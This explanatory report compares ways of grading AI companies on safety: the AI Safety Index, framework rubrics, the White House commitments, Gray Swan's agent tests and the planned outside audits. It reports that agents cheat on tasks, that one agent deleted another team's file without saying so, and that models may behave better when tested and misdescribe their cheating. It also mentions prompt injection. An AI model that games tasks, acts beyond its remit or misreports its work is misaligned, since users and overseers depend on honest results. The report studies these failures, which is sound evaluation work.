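A serious argument for making a pause conditional is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a developer with weaker safeguards. The reviewers answer that conditional pledges encourage a race to the bottom. If four companies will each stop only when the other three do, all four can keep their word while none of them stops. The two sides disagree largely about whether one company's pause would put real pressure on the others, which nobody has tested.

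In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. The institute objects that these statements depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) included a reply from only one of the nine companies, Mistral, which wasn't one of the four. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

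Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. But it also lost marks for performing badly on safety tests and for having no published safety framework, and an open-weight developer can publish one as easily as any other company.

Anthropic's retreat was barely visible in the index's grades. One reviewer thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, and its overall score was 0.02 points higher than a year earlier. The rest of the framework may have improved enough to compensate. Anyone who read only the overall grade would still have missed the retreat, which the reviewers considered the most troubling development of the year.

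### Scoring the text of a safety framework

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) uses a more detailed rubric and scores only the frameworks. It scores those of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which are based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible.

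The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so differences between companies only partly explain the low scores. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a clear threshold for pausing development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The figures in the companies' frameworks define how large a harm has to be before the policy applies, but not how likely it may be before the company has to act. According to the institute's summary, OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's August 2025 policy concerns events with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A limit on acceptable risk would need both a size and a probability, such as "less than a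 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a hundred people".

The company would then have to turn the limit into something it can measure. Risk managers do this with pairs of indicators, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. A hypothetical rule might require that if a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse it for hacking. An auditor could check both numbers. If the framework only commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards for a "highly capable" model, the company can later argue that almost any safeguards were appropriate.

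People who score documents can work from public text, and others can check their reading line by line. But a well-written framework may have no effect on what engineers do, a gap known as decoupling, and a company with a poor framework may be more careful than the document suggests. The rubric also doesn't independently confirm the AI Safety Index, because the institute's four indicators for frameworks use the same four headings. The institute took these from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. It also used SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading.

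### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. They promised, for example, to have their models tested before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy without the developer's safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

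A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise. It might have excellent security and tell nobody, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of a security system. Missing audits in New York were just as hard to interpret. The researchers recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. For security, an outside expert could inspect the system and publish only the conclusion.

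The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, also wrote to companies that had signed, including Amazon, and requested a statement on their progress. This can bring out information that isn't on a website, but the company still chooses what to report.

The commitments were often vague, which limits what any score can show. A company that promises to "invest in" security has kept its word if it spends anything. Researchers scoring such a promise have to decide what it should have meant, and a company that scores badly can reply that it never promised that much.

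### Testing what the models do

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models instead of reading documents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened to the public in December 2026, has results from 17 tests of how models behave. One measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work by appearing to succeed without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

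*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's two best models cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%.

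Gray Swan's tests give direct evidence of how systems behave, which a framework can't provide. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. A company can improve its score only by changing its models, though the changes could help on this kind of test and not elsewhere. An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road.

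The results are less precise than they look. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two Anthropic models at 4.1%, has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, which separates it clearly from Grok but only narrowly from GPT-6.2 Astra.

The ranking also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In an earlier test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model cheated less often than OpenAI's. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each. Those were older models working on hacking exercises, so the two tests can both be right. OpenAI's newest model in that test cheated in 12.6% of runs,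 and a gap at least as large as the one between it and Claude 4.7 Opus would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the two were equally likely to cheat.

Asking the models about cheating would not be a good substitute for either test. The AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Do the rankings agree?

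Four companies have published results in both the AI Safety Index and the figures above from Gray Swan.

| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, frameworks | Safety Index, current harms | Cheating rate of its best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 8.0% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 50.9% |

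The two orders are the same except that Anthropic and OpenAI change places. Four companies are far too few to show that companies with better safety policies build better-behaved models. Two random orders of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. The result also depends on which model represents each company. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represented Google, Google would rank below xAI.

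Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the policies caused the behaviour. The companies at the top of both lists also have a lot of money and many researchers, who can both write detailed policies and train reliable agents. A better test would be to follow the same companies over several years and see whether changes in policy come before changes in behaviour.

The two approaches also assess different things. Gray Swan can test whether an agent deletes another team's files today, but no test of a current model can show whether its developer would hold back a more dangerous one next year. Outsiders can judge that only from the company's promises, its record of keeping earlier ones, and who inside it could stop a release. The Safety Index covers all three. Its reviewers noted, for example, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that no one at xAI has clear authority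 to act when a model crosses a threshold.

### Can advocates grade fairly?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and poor grades for the industry help to make that case. In early 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios points out that several of the reviewers are also prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation.

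The reviewers' views on AI risk affect the level of the grades more than their order. The reviewers grade against an absolute standard, and people who think AI could escape human control will set that standard high. A panel that thought such fears exaggerated might have given Anthropic an A-, but it would have had less reason to put xAI above Anthropic.

Some indicators build the institute's views into the ranking. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A third covers companies' positions on proposed laws, so a company that sincerely thinks a safety bill is badly written can lose marks for saying so.

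The first two can't have much effect on the leaders. If the reviewers weighted the ten indicators on information sharing equally, those two together would be worth at most 0.14 points of the overall score:

4.3 × (2 / 10) × (1 / 6) = 0.14

Anthropic was 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. But Z.ai, which answered the survey, was only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

A more general objection is that the marks are subjective. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how well the reviewers agreed, so readers can't tell agreement from a serious dispute. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C and an F, the average of 1.67 would round down to a D+, the same result as if all three had given it a D+. The full report shows that reviewers did sometimes differ. When judging how some lower-ranked companies treat whistleblowers, some reviewers found little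 to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported.

Publishing the reviewers' grades without names would largely solve this. Replacing their judgement with fixed points might make the index worse. For example, Meta's reasonable whistleblowing policy would earn points under a strict checklist, but the reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

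Reviewers sometimes gave credit to companies without a published safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none but got a D- in that domain, partly for signing a general set of industry commitments that one reviewer dismissed as generic. DeepSeek had signed the same commitments and got an F, although reviewers also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having dedicated safety teams. The institute also has to assume that what companies report is true, so a false survey answer could raise a company's grade.

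Gray Swan has a different conflict of interest. It sells private tests to AI developers, and Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* notes that Zico Kolter, one of its founders, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's model came first in Gray Swan's ranking. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its data. The published data helps, but outsiders can't fully repeat the tests because the test items are private. It would be useful for a tester with no ties to OpenAI to confirm the results.

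### Has a grade changed what a company does?

There is no well-documented case of an AI company changing a safety practice because of one of these grades. The closest evidence comes from Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, who told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that companies had at first shown little interest in taking part. But Tegmark has a stake in the index being effective, and answering a survey is not a change in safety practice.

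Meta looks like the company most likely to have changed its practices in response to its grades. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers praised its new April 2026 framework for describing possible threats in more detail. But Meta had also changed its leadership, and deadlines under American and European laws were approaching. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks.

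There is clearer evidence that the law has influenced companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. California's law on advanced AI uses almost exactly the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. No comparable evidence links a framework to a grade.

Bad grades may still influence companies in ways the public doesn't see. An employee who wants outside testing may find it easier to get a budget after the company receives a bad grade, and the company would have little reason to announce this. The Future of Life Institute publishes specific recommendations for each company, which makes such effects easier to look for. For example, it advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did that, researchers could ask the people involved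 whether the recommendation influenced the decision.

### The outside auditors of 2026

Most of these rubrics are limited because their scorers see only what companies show them. Auditors with access to internal records could check much more. For instance, the institute reports that some outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. An auditor could establish how long that period was and what the models did during it.

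Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements a voluntary September accord with President Trump, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The six companies do not include Mistral or the Chinese companies in the Safety Index. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits for some developers.

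Nobody yet knows what standards the auditors will apply. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so a company will choose its auditor before it knows what the audit has to cover. "Internal controls" usually means procedures, such as who must approve a release and what records they keep. Auditing these procedures could confirm that a company follows its own safety framework, which would be a real improvement on scoring the framework's text. It would not by itself show that the framework is strict enough, or that the company's agents don't cheat.

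The companies will also choose the auditors. Lam and colleagues would consider such auditors independent only under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. As in New York, how useful the audits are will also depend on whether the public sees the findings.
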